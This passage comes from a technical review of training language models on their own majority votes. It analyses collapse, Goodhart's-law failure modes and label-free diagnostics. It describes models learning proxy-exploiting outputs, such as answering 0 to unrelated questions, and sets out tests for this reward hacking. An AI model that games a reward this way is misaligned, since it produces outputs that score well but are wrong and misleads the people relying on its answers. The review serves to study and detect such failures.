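The order of the two effects depends on where the model is more confident. Suppose instead that the right answer has the highest probability, at only 0.4, on 35% of questions, while on the other 65% a wrong answer leads with 0.6 and the right one has 0.3. Accuracy then falls from 0.335 to about 0.321 before rising to 0.35, a shape Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking. In this simple two-group model, accuracy can rise and then fall only if the leading answer starts with a higher probability on the questions where it is right.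 Accuracy can therefore decline later even if vote share predicts correctness well at the start.

Accuracy rises by less than one percentage point in the first example, but some of the models trained on votes doubled their accuracy. Sharpening can have a much larger effect when the wrong answers are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 15% of the time and each wrong answer less often, sharpening can raise its accuracy on that question from 15% to 100%.

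### Declines that sharpening can't explain

Pure sharpening ends with the model giving its initial majority answer to every question, so accuracy ends at the level of a majority vote by the untrained model. In the first example, accuracy peaks and then falls toward 40%. The accuracy of trained models can fall much further. In a run by He and colleagues with fixed rewards and no new samples, test accuracy dropped to zero. They present this as confirmation that training reaches the limit their formula predicts, but the formula covers only the questions used in training and doesn't explain why the model should lose its ability to solve others.

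Majority answers can also change from wrong to right. This must have happened in the two Qwen2.5 mathematics models that became more accurate than their own 1,024-sample majority votes.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracked individual problems through the training of three models, with 64 samples per vote. The models solved 44.5% of the problems before training and continued to solve them. Accuracy declined on 21.6% of the problems, and the models learned to solve only 0.7%.

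The paper then reports results for the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had lost or never learned by the end of training. The correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems early in training, but almost none by the final third. Some decline was guaranteed because the problems were chosen for being failed at the end, so the 58% is weak evidence about a typical problem. The losses are still inconsistent with a stable majority, because under pure sharpening an answer that wins the vote should keep winning.

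The size of the damage is less clear. The paper classifies 53.8% of Llama's MATH-500 problems as degraded, but reports that accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If the model had solved every other problem and none of the degraded ones, its accuracy would be only 46.2%. So it must still have solved some of the degraded problems fairly often, unless the degradation and accuracy figures come from different points in training.

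Shared weights are the most obvious reason for changes of this kind, because an update for one question also affects answers to others and can improve them. He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-reward sample was usually wrong. The model's greedy answers to two other problems nevertheless went from wrong to right. But those were the same two that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to correct, and the result may not extend to typical problems.

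The same spreading can also ruin a model. In the simplest model in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, every question has two possible answers. The preference for one of them combines a part specific to that question with a part common to all questions, such as a bias toward a particular value. With N questions, each specific part receives 1/N of the training signal, while the common part receives the signal from every question.

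If half the questions favor one answer and half favor the other, their effects on the common part cancel. Sampling noise upsets this balance slightly, and the imbalance grows while enough questions are undecided. With three samples per vote, and if the model is equally confident on every question, a question is undecided when its leading answer has a probability below about 79%. Sharpening eventually settles the questions and stops the growth, but this takes longer when there are more questions, so the imbalance grows for longer.

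In one set of simulations, the initial majority was right on 80% of questions, so pure sharpening would have ended at 80% accuracy. With more than about 540 questions, most runs instead converged on giving the same answer to every question, and the reward rose to 1 while accuracy fell to chance. Halving the strength of the common part's effect on each answer raised this threshold more than fourfold.

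The paper also reports an experiment with a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained to pick which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version whose design ruled out a common shift never collapsed, and adding such a shift back made it collapse. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in that network. The theory was less successful at predicting collapse in advance. Predictions based on the starting network were right in 71% of cases, and almost all the errors underestimated the risk. The digit task is also far simpler than the problems that language models train on.

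### A race between two close answers

The majority answer can change even when a model trains on a single question, because the votes are noisy. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often the second most likely answer overtakes the first. If two answers are nearly tied, chance largely decides which one gets more votes, and each time an answer wins, it becomes slightly more likely to win again. The earliest votes matter most, because once one answer is clearly ahead, the reward keeps widening its lead.

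They call the result a lock-in law. Let g be the initial gap, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If each answer had its own separate weights, the runner-up would win with probability

P(Z > g / (s√η))

Here Z is a standard normal variable, η is the effective step size, and s is a noise constant that one can calculate before training. The formula becomes exact as the steps become very small.

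In one simulation with eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the time, which means the initial gap was about half the standard deviation of the noise. By the formula, making the steps four times smaller would halve the noise and reduce the runner-up's chance of winning to about 15%.

The stable majority in He and colleagues' theorem corresponds to a gap between the leading answers that is large compared with the noise. When the gap is small, noise can change which answer wins, so accuracy can end above or below that of the initial vote. In the first two-group example, a wrong answer leads the right one by 0.4 to 0.3 on 60% of questions. If the right answer overtook the wrong one on a fifth of those questions and kept its lead wherever it started ahead, accuracy would end at 52% instead of 40%. Noise can also lower accuracy by making right answers lose their lead.

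Because all the answers depend on the same weights, updates that make trailing answers less likely also affect the two leading answers, and may hold one back more than the other. The runner-up can therefore be more likely to win from the start. Smaller training steps reduce the noise but not this effect, so they make the winner more predictable but don't always keep the initial leader ahead.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. They trained with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to the frozen original weights. In each main run, the model trained on one question until one letter reached 95% probability. Before each run, they measured how updates would affect all ten letters and simulated the race between the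 letters 2,000 times.

The simulations predicted quite well whether the initial leader would win. On runs with an uncertain outcome and no third letter likely to interfere, their Brier scores ranged from 0.116 to 0.144 across the three models. The version that ignored the effect of shared weights scored between 0.172 and 0.269, and for the Llama model it did worse than guessing.

The initial leader lost more often when the model was trained on many questions together. It won 68% of the time in sets of 64 questions, close to the predicted 67%, and 83% of the time when the questions didn't share weights. The assumption of a stable majority was therefore wrong for almost a third of the questions in these sets. Once a letter had reached 95%, though, it kept its lead. Hwang and colleagues continued training some sets for 300 steps, and the leading letter didn't change for any of the 1,792 questions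 already decided in them.

The main limitation is that every answer was a single token, a letter whose probability researchers can read directly from the model. The law doesn't yet cover free-form answers, such as solutions to a mathematics problem, where countless different solutions can reach the same number. The runs also used LoRA, which changed the network little enough that measurements of the starting model remained useful throughout training. That may not hold when all the weights change. The runs had no KL penalty. The predicted probabilities were too extreme for the two smaller models and not extreme enough for the largest. The law also predicts only which letter the model will settle on, so turning its predictions into an accuracy curve would require knowing which letters are right.

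### How much exploration prevents collapse

If training removes correct answers that trail in the vote, one possible remedy is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, use "exploration" for any term in the reward or the training objective that keeps probability spread over many answers. They found three regimes, depending on its strength:

- Below a lower boundary, the model always ends up concentrated on one answer.
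- Above an upper boundary, it always ends up spread over many answers.
- Between the two, the outcome depends on how concentrated the model is at the start.

In the simplest case, there are n possible answers, and the reward for each is the probability that another sample agrees with it. Exploration pulls the answers toward equal probability. The lower boundary is 1/n and the upper boundary is n/(4(n − 1)), so with ten answers they are 0.10 and 0.28. For a majority-vote reward with groups of 16 samples, the boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77.

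In the middle regime, preventing a collapse takes less exploration than reversing one. In the simplest case with ten answers, if one answer starts with 20% of the probability and the others share the rest equally, an exploration strength just above 0.18 prevents collapse. If the leading answer starts with 40%, the strength needed is about 0.27. If it starts with half or more, only a strength above the upper boundary prevents collapse.

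A more practical form of exploration gives a bonus for rare answers. A sample whose answer appears k times in a group of G receives an extra c·log(G/k). Suppose the model has nearly collapsed, so that G − 1 samples agree and one differs. The odd sample earns c·log G, and each of the others earns 1 + c·log(G/(G − 1)). The odd sample earns more when c·log(G − 1) is greater than 1, so the bonus works against collapse when

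c > 1/log(G − 1)

The threshold is about 0.37 for groups of 16 and 0.51 for groups of 8. A smaller bonus is enough for larger groups because a lone answer is rarer in them.

This threshold assumes that the bonus is added to the reward before the rescaling step in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. When nearly all the samples agree, the standard deviation is small, so the division greatly magnifies the vote's effect. A bonus added after the division isn't magnified, so it has to be larger. For groups of 16, the required coefficient is then about 0.94 to 1.07 for a model that still gives varied answers, and 1.53 for one that almost always gives the same answer.

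The same reasoning helps explain why some common remedies only delay a collapse. In Hwang and Hwang's analysis, a higher sampling temperature changes how fast the model collapses but not whether it does. This fits He and colleagues' finding that higher temperatures kept training stable for longer. A KL penalty acts partly as exploration, but it is usually applied after the division. From a rough comparison, Hwang and Hwang estimate that the coefficient of 0.001 used in TTRL is far below the lower boundary. The 0.005 used by He and colleagues would probably be too low as well.

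### More right answers among the samples

Hwang and Hwang tested the rare-answer bonus with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 128 free-form problems from MATH-500. They used the answer key to select problems so that the most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Each vote used eight samples, so the predicted threshold was 0.51. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of the samples that contained an answer gave the same one. They left out problems that were already close to collapse at the start or had too many samples without an answer.

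After 200 steps without the bonus, 66% to 79% of the remaining problems had collapsed, depending on the random seed. When the bonus was added before the division with a coefficient of 0.6, at most 2% had collapsed. The same coefficient was far too weak when the bonus was added after the division, and 62% to 77% collapsed. Tests with other coefficients showed that the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it. The predicted thresholds for a model that hasn't collapsed, 0.51 and 1.38 respectively, fall within these ranges.

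Preventing collapse had mixed effects on accuracy.

| Measure | Before training | Votes only | Votes and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers right | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Problems with at least one right answer in 32 samples | Not reported | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Right answers when another model picks the best of 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept right answers available on many more problems, but it also removed most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. The last row shows the results when a separate reward model chose among 32 samples. The bonus did better than training on votes alone, but the untrained model did best, so in this experiment someone with a good way to select answers was better off not training at all. The experiment covered only one model and a deliberately difficult selection of problems, so the tradeoff could differ for other models or problems.

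Exploration of this kind also can't correct a wrong majority, because the vote and the bonus both depend only on how often each answer appears. Hwang and Hwang show that any exploration that treats all answers alike keeps them, on average, in the same order of frequency. If a wrong answer starts with 40% and the right one with 30%, a stronger bonus can narrow the gap but can't put the right answer ahead.

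This result describes the average effect of training on a single question. Noise in the votes can still reverse the order of answers with similar vote counts, and shared weights can also change the order. In a separate multiple-choice test by Hwang and Hwang, some questions that had already collapsed switched to a different letter. But neither noise nor shared weights systematically favor the right answer.

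Encouraging variety across questions has the same weakness. In the digit experiment, *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* added a bonus for using both answers about equally often across a batch. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed a pattern unrelated to the sums. Hwang and Hwang conclude that correcting wrong majority answers requires a signal that treats right and wrong answers differently, such as a verifier that can reject a popular wrong answer.

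## Telling regressional decline from adversarial decline

When accuracy falls behind a rising consistency score, the score may be noisy (regressional decline), or the model may have learned to produce outputs that score well without being right (adversarial decline). More samples per vote or larger batches can reduce the damage from noise, but they do little against adversarial decline, which usually requires a different score or an outside check.

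### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The usual vocabulary for these failures comes from Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy measures the goal imperfectly, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise.
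- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the intervention itself breaks the relationship. If informative answers tend to be long, for example, length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't improve it.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals breaks the relationship.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional case with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate may not be the best player. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply outside the measured range.

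Strictly speaking, decline is adversarial only if the optimizer works against the measure. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the reward without a separate goal of defeating it. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial effects in their experiments because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They attributed the fall in gold score mainly to extremal effects.

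Many recorded collapses of consistency-trained models, such as the 3-billion-parameter model that answered 0 to unrelated science questions, could equally be called extremal. Agreement between samples may have been a useful sign of correctness in the starting model, but training moved the model to a point where its answers no longer depended on the question. Here, adversarial decline has a wider meaning that includes such cases. It is any fall in accuracy that happens because the optimizer finds outputs that score well for reasons unrelated to correctness, whether or not anything intends it.

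### What noise alone does

Gao and colleagues describe regressional decline with a simple model in which the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise. If both have normal distributions, then

expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With variances of 1 and 0.5, the fraction is 2/3. A proxy gain of 3 therefore comes with an expected gold gain of 2, and a proxy gain of 6 with an expected gold gain of 4. The shortfall doubles from 1 to 2, but the expected gold score never falls, so regressional decline in this model is only a growing gap between the two scores.

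The formula is exact for normal noise and approximately right for noise confined to a very narrow range. Gao and colleagues' gold scores did begin to fall, so they concluded that either their noise did not meet these assumptions or another mechanism was involved.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional error is the easiest kind to correct, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Someone who knew the variances would expect a gain of 2 instead of 3. The discount corrects the forecast, but it can change which output is chosen only if some scores are noisier than others. Vote shares do differ in noise, since a share of 0.75 from four samples is much less reliable than the same share from 64 and so needs a larger discount.

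A majority-vote reward is always 0 or 1, so its errors can't be normally distributed, but Wilson and colleagues prove a similar result. If each true-label reward flips independently with probability ε, the expected update points in the same direction as the true-label update, but its length is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% as long. These random errors slow learning without reversing it, as long as fewer than half of the rewards flip.

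### Declines without an adversary

Noise can lower the gold score if it is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is heavy-tailed and the gold score is not, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in the gold score.

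This works because a rare output can have an enormous error. Suppose the starting model produces a certain output once in a million attempts. Its gold score is average, but its proxy score is 1,000 points too high. If training raises its frequency to 1 in 100, the average proxy score rises by about 10, while the average gold score stays the same. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, so a KL penalty barely discourages the change.

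Less extreme error can also produce a peak. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse a gold score spread evenly between 0 and 1, with independent error that follows a power law. They select only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold increases, the average gold score of the selected outputs rises, then falls back to its value without selection.

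Suppose the chance of an error of at least x is proportional to x^−2.5, as in one of their examples. To reach a proxy score of 2, an output with a gold score of 1 needs an error of at least 1, which is 5.7 times as likely as the error of at least 2 that an output with a gold score of 0 needs. To reach a proxy score of 101, the two outputs need errors of at least 100 and 101, which are almost equally likely, so the gold score has little effect on which outputs reach the threshold. If errors are usually small, the average gold score of the outputs that reach the threshold is close to 1 at a threshold of about 1, but it drops to 0.64 at a threshold of 2 and 0.50 at 101.

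A high initial correlation between the proxy and the gold score offers limited protection against decline. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, selecting outputs with a proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 may become counterproductive once one keeps less than about the top 48%. At a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is 14%. If the errors are exponentially distributed, the average gold score instead levels off and stays there.

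These results assume that the error is independent of the gold score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If the gold score and the error are jointly normal and the gold score varies more than the error, the gold score still rises without limit. The expected gain per point of proxy is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the gold score, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With no covariance, this is Gao and colleagues' formula.

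Without the condition on the variances, the gold score can fall even when every distribution is normal. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the formula gives −0.25, so the gold score falls from the start. Worse outputs have such large positive errors that they receive higher proxy scores.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a heavy-tailed example in which outputs with lower gold scores tend to have larger errors. In this example, selection drives the gold score down to its minimum instead of back to its starting average. For one choice of tail, doubling a high selection threshold cuts the expected gold score to about a quarter of its previous value.

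Dependence may be a better explanation than heavy tails for the declines measured with reward models. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would have taken about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They suspect that responses with large errors tend to be bad in other ways.

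An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how dependence can lower the gold score without heavy tails. The gold score has a normal distribution with variance 1, and the proxy is exactly right except when the gold score is between −1 and 1, where it has normal error with variance 4. The expected gold score falls from about 0.74 at a threshold of 1 to 0.34 at a threshold of 3. Kwa and colleagues state that it tends to 0 as the threshold rises further, but for these distributions it tends to 1, because outputs at the upper end of the noisy range need the smallest error to pass the threshold.

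### Heavy tails and bounded scores

A vote share or a majority-vote reward can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense because it never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues note that any bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. An output that appears in 1% of responses can add at most 0.01 to the average reward, however wrong its score is, so a model has to change a large share of its responses to raise the average substantially.

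El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law example doesn't contradict this, because its errors have no upper limit even though its gold score lies between 0 and 1. If both scores lie between 0 and 1, the error can only range from −1 to 1.

A bounded score can still be badly wrong because of dependence. The vote share is 1 whenever the answers are unanimous, whether they are right or wrong, and the bound on the error doesn't determine which of these training will produce.

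Some other scores, such as self-certainty, have no such limit. Self-certainty is about 1.6 when a model assigns 99% and 1% to two candidate tokens, but 6.2 when it assigns 99.9999% and 0.0001%. It could therefore have heavy-tailed error in principle, though showing that it does would require comparing many scores with correct answers. Violations of logical rules can also be arbitrarily large, but an optimizer pushes them down towards their minimum of zero.

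### Whether wrong votes push in the same direction

During training, the combined effect of errors across questions can matter more than the size of any single error. Wilson and colleagues measured this by comparing gradients, which give the direction of change in a model's weights that raises the reward fastest. They calculated a gradient for each sampled solution and compressed it to about 65,000 numbers. They could then combine the same gradients using either majority-vote rewards or true labels.

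They compared the resulting updates by their cosine, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Even two true-label updates from different questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. Wilson and colleagues therefore divided the questions into two halves and corrected for this variation:

corrected cosine = X / √(Y × Z)

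X is the cosine between a majority-vote update from one half and a true-label update from the other. Y is the cosine between the true-label updates from the two halves, and Z is the cosine between the majority-vote updates. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X was 0.834, Y was 0.842 and Z was 0.831, which gives 0.997.

The corrected cosine was between 0.99 and 1.02 for all five models (Qwen and Llama, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters), and each 95% interval included 1. So at the start of training, majority votes and true labels pushed each model in the same direction on average.

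A wrong label does little harm because most of the change in a model's answer to one question comes from the other questions in the batch. With 64 to 128 questions per update, the question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change. In the first training batch for a 4-billion-parameter model, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions. By a first-order estimate, the update based on majority votes still increased the expected true-label reward on 82% of them.

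Wilson and colleagues then corrupted true labels in two ways, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They flipped rewards either at random or, by a shared rule, for the longest correct and shortest incorrect solutions.

| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

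Randomly flipping labels did not change the direction of the update, although the 30% result was too noisy for a reliable interval. When the same share of errors followed the shared rule, the update eventually turned away from the true-label direction. Under that rule, the model learned to prefer short solutions on every question, so the errors added up instead of cancelling.

### How errors cancel in a large batch

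Wilson and colleagues divide the majority-vote update into a part along the true-label update and a part perpendicular to it. Misdirection, R, is the length of the perpendicular part divided by the length of the true-label update. It satisfies

R² = ε × r² × (1 + (εB − 1)k) / (1 + (B − 1)g)

Here ε is the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong, B is the number of questions in the batch, and r is the typical length of one question's error divided by the typical length of one question's true-label gradient. The average alignment between errors on different questions is k, and the same average for true-label gradients is g.

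Suppose 30% of labels are wrong, r is 1 and g is 0.02, which is close to the 0.022 that Wilson and colleagues measured in the 4-billion-parameter model on questions where the majority answer was right.

| Questions in the batch | Misdirection if errors are unaligned (k = 0) | Misdirection if errors are aligned (k = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Limit for very large batches | 0 | 0.30 |

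Unaligned errors partly cancel across a batch, while the true-label gradients reinforce each other. A larger batch can't remove aligned errors, because they grow as fast as the true-label gradients. A misdirection of 0.3 turns the update by only about 17 degrees if its component along the true-label direction keeps its full length. That may do little damage in one step, but it could matter if the deviation points the same way for hundreds of steps.

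In the 4-billion-parameter model, errors from majority votes had an average alignment of 0.0002 to 0.0004 at the start, no higher than with random rewards. The average was about the same after 10 and 20 steps.

Unaligned errors may correspond to regressional decline because they behave like noise, and aligned errors may correspond to adversarial decline because they favor a kind of output that training can exploit everywhere. This is an interpretation that Wilson and colleagues do not establish. A widely shared misconception, for example, could align the errors without anything most people would call exploitation.

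### What the gradient results leave open

Similar updates didn't produce equally good models. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps of training on votes, compared with 84.5% after training on true labels. In an earlier comparison on the hardest problems, doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap, which suggests ordinary batch noise wasn't the main cause.

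Errors may add up across steps even if they cancel within each one. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors at nine successive steps and found an average cosine between them of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for true-label gradients. The accumulated error grew slightly faster than a random walk would. Nine steps are too few to predict what happens after several hundred.

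The training runs lasted only 26 steps, so they ended long before the collapses that Shafayat et al. and He et al. observed. They also used one model, from a family that can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Wilson et al. didn't analyse the period after step 15, when the entropy of the vote-trained model rose sharply.

The main comparison also leaves out questions on which all samples were right or all were wrong, because true labels give no update on those questions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this excluded 92 of 256 questions. Including them hardly changed the corrected cosine but raised misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75. Voting cannot pick a right answer when every sample is wrong, so excluding these questions makes the main result somewhat more favorable to voting than a full batch would be.

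### Diagnostic tests

No single test reliably separates noise from exploitation, but several tests together can narrow the possibilities.

| Test | Suggests regressional decline | Suggests adversarial decline | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the votes again with fresh samples | High scores fall or majority answers change | Wrong answers keep winning by large margins | An ordinary misconception also survives a new vote |
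| Measure held-out consistency checks | Consistency improves on other checks too | Only the optimized score improves | Constant answers pass many checks, and harmless gains may not carry over |
| Compare selection with training at equal proxy gain | Accuracy is similar | Accuracy is much lower after training | General improvements from training can hide exploitation |
| Measure error coherence | Errors are unaligned and the corrected cosine is near 1 | Errors are aligned and the corrected cosine is well below 1 | The result covers only one checkpoint, and alignment alone doesn't measure harm |
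| Read the outputs | Mistakes vary and relate to the question | Answers are constant, repetitive or unrelated to the reasoning | Exploitation can produce varied, plausible answers |

A new vote must use new samples from the same checkpoint. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers, the winner's share averages 0.75 among the three original samples but would average 0.5 in a new set.

Some changes in majority answers are also due to sampling. Wilson and colleagues compared two sets of 32 samples from the same checkpoint on 134 difficult problems. Of the 79 majority answers that were right in one set, 10 were wrong in the other. Only 3 of 68 correct majority answers became wrong between the starting model and step 20 of training on votes, so those losses aren't evidence that training damaged the model. The comparison isn't exact, because the votes before and after training used 64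 samples and were less noisy.

On the same problems, 13 of 66 wrong majorities (19.7%) became right during training, compared with 7.3% from resampling alone. The model didn't train on these problems, so the improvement must have come from updates on other questions.

ArbitrageForecaster reliably improved consistency only on the rules it optimized, but its accuracy didn't clearly fall. A lack of improvement on held-out checks therefore shows that the gain was narrow, not that the optimizer found an exploit. Improvement on held-out checks can also mislead, because a model that answers 0 to everything is perfectly consistent when a question is rephrased. A more useful check would change a quantity so that the correct answer must change too.

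Selection can only choose among outputs that the starting model already produces, while training can move the model towards outputs that were previously very rare. If training leads to much lower accuracy than selection at the same proxy gain, the extra decline is probably not due only to errors that were already present in the score.

Suppose a starting model gets 40% of single answers and 50% of majority answers right, and its single answers match the majority 60% of the time. Using the majority answer for a random half of the questions and a single answer for the rest gives an average reward of 0.8 and an accuracy of 45%. If errors in the starting votes are the only problem, a trained model that earns the same reward against those votes should have similar accuracy. An accuracy of 30% would need another explanation.

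A small difference between two optimizers' results is weak evidence of adversarial decline, because the optimizers work differently. Gao and colleagues got somewhat different results from best-of-n and reinforcement learning even at equal proxy scores, but that doesn't prove that only one method exploited the reward model.

The **error coherence** test requires correct answers and access to the model's gradients. Error alignment should be reported with the corrected cosine, since alignment can be high even when the overall direction is still good. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, a learned reward model had the highest error alignment of any reward, at 0.054, but its corrected cosine was 0.982. A reward for response length had an error alignment of only 0.014 and a corrected cosine of −0.415.

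The test also applies only to the checkpoint where it is run, so a cosine near 1 at step 20 doesn't rule out exploitation at step 500. Researchers would have to repeat the test at later checkpoints. Wilson and colleagues measured raw gradients, but common optimizers rescale each weight's gradient, which may change the direction of the update.

**Reading the outputs.** A model that works out 68.4 grams and then answers 0 gives strong evidence of exploitation. Counting the most common final answers across a test set can reveal such cases quickly. Answers such as 0, 1 or 2 may be common because they are often correct, so the counts should be compared with the starting model's. Varied answers don't rule out exploitation, as the digit task described earlier showed.

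### Why a peak identifies neither cause

The gold score can peak and then fall even when the optimizer has not found an exploit. Sharpening alone can cause this, as the two-group example showed, and so can heavy-tailed error that is independent of the gold score. A peak therefore doesn't prove exploitation, even though normally distributed, independent noise never makes the gold score fall.

Exploitation can also occur without a visible peak in accuracy. Accuracy may fall from the first step, or training may improve formatting and other general skills enough to hide the damage. He et al. saw test accuracy rise while every majority label in a small training set became wrong.

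How far accuracy falls is more informative. Sharpening can't explain a final accuracy far below that of the starting model's majority vote. The cause could be exploitation or general damage from the training settings, and a control run with true labels helps distinguish the two.

The nearly random text that followed the collapse reported by Shafayat and colleagues is much better evidence that a model has stopped solving the problems than a sudden rise in agreement, because agreement also rose suddenly in one of He and colleagues' single-problem runs, where the majority answer never changed.

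Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the point of breakdown in advance and that AI development therefore needs a limit on optimization. The heavy-tail results partly support this argument, since the peak depends on rare errors that a small test may miss. But these results don't show that every proxy has a harmful breaking point, and a trusted audit set can still reveal a decline once it begins.

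### The puzzle of revisited questions

Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to cause more problems when a model trains on the same questions repeatedly, because the errors can accumulate, so they recommend fresh and varied questions. But when He and colleagues varied the dataset size, only the runs on the smallest datasets, which the model revisited most often, didn't collapse.

One possible explanation is that repeated errors accumulate only until the samples agree, which happens sooner in a small set. This fits *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, where larger sets made a common shift more likely.

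The two studies may also describe damage to accuracy on different sets of questions. He and colleagues judged collapse mainly by accuracy on questions outside the training set. A model could learn to repeat wrong answers to its 32 training questions and still be able to solve others. Their run with wrong majority labels had roughly this outcome, though it lasted only 100 steps.

Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels from the starting model were nearly as accurate at step 20 as fresh votes (33% against 35%), but delivered only 63% of the true-label part of the update, compared with 98% for fresh votes. They therefore favor fresh votes. Shafayat and colleagues found fixed labels more stable over a longer run. Both findings could be right, because an update that delivers less of the useful signal also acts partly like a lower learning rate. Slower training may be less efficient at first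 but take longer to break down.

Wilson and colleagues didn't test repeated questions directly, so their warning remains a prediction. Researchers could test it directly by training the same model once on 32 questions and once on 512, with the same batch size and number of steps, and measuring the cosine between errors at different steps. If accumulation causes the collapse, errors in the larger set should keep pointing in a similar direction, while errors in the smaller set should shrink as the samples begin to agree.

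## Detecting the breakdown without correct answers

Several tests that help explain a decline in accuracy require correct answers. When those are unavailable, it would be useful to detect a breakdown from the model's outputs alone, but this can work only so well.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. At the start of training, 70% of its samples for each question are "yes", and at the end 99% are. If the correct answer is always yes, accuracy rises from 70% to 99%. If it is always no, accuracy falls from 30% to 1%. If it is yes for half the questions, accuracy stays at 50%. The outputs, vote shares, entropy, answer lengths and KL divergence are identical in all three cases.

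Any test computed from those outputs raises an alarm equally often whether accuracy rises or collapses. A test that gives a false alarm in 5% of runs where accuracy rises therefore detects only 5% of otherwise identical runs where accuracy collapses.

A mathematics problem has only one possible answer key, so a good enough checker could work it out. To do so, the checker has to solve the problem or verify a solution, which is more than measuring agreement. A detector that does neither needs an assumption about how the outputs relate to correctness. Anyone who uses such a detector should state the assumption, because the detector fails when the assumption is false.

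Even without correct answers, counting how many of a model's answers have changed gives an upper limit on how much its accuracy could have changed. Suppose the majority answers to 1,000 fixed questions differ from the starting model's on 40 of them. Whatever the correct answers are, the share of majority answers that are correct can't have risen or fallen by more than 4 percentage points. This limit can rule out a large decline early in a run, when few answers have changed, but if 400 have changed, accuracy could have moved by up to 40 points in either direction.

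### Entropy, diversity and answer length

The simplest warning signs are falling entropy, fewer different answers per question and an average vote share close to 1. They are reliable only if healthy training wouldn't narrow a model's answers this much.

Some runs fit this assumption. He and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5-based models with 1.5 billion parameters on majority votes. The average vote share stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 for the mathematics model and for the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It reached 1.0 by step 180 for the instruction-tuned model and for the base model, whose reward accuracy also collapsed.

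But the vote share also approached 1 in a run with only 32 training questions, where accuracy remained stable, so an alarm based on vote share would have gone off there too.

Entropy can also be high when training fails. The collapsed model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment wrote nearly random text, which has high entropy. When He and colleagues trained on self-certainty at a temperature of 1.2, entropy stayed high throughout, but test scores were lower than at 1.0. He and colleagues' base models from the Qwen and Llama families started training with higher entropy than the fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner, and the researchers concluded that entropy alone can't predict how well a model will train.

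Answer length and repetition are just as easy to record, by counting the tokens in each answer and measuring the share of text that repeats earlier text. This check assumes that the same kind of problem should keep taking about the same amount of writing to solve. It would have caught the very short answers produced by training on the probability of the complete answer, and the repetition produced by training on entropy. It could also have raised a false alarm on code, where answers got shorter even with rewards from real test cases. It would probably have missed the model that calculated a mass of 68.4 grams and then answered 0, because the solution itself could have been a normal length.

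### Answer flip rates

A flip is a change in the majority answer to a question from one training step to the next. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes the flip rate as an early warning that needs no labels:

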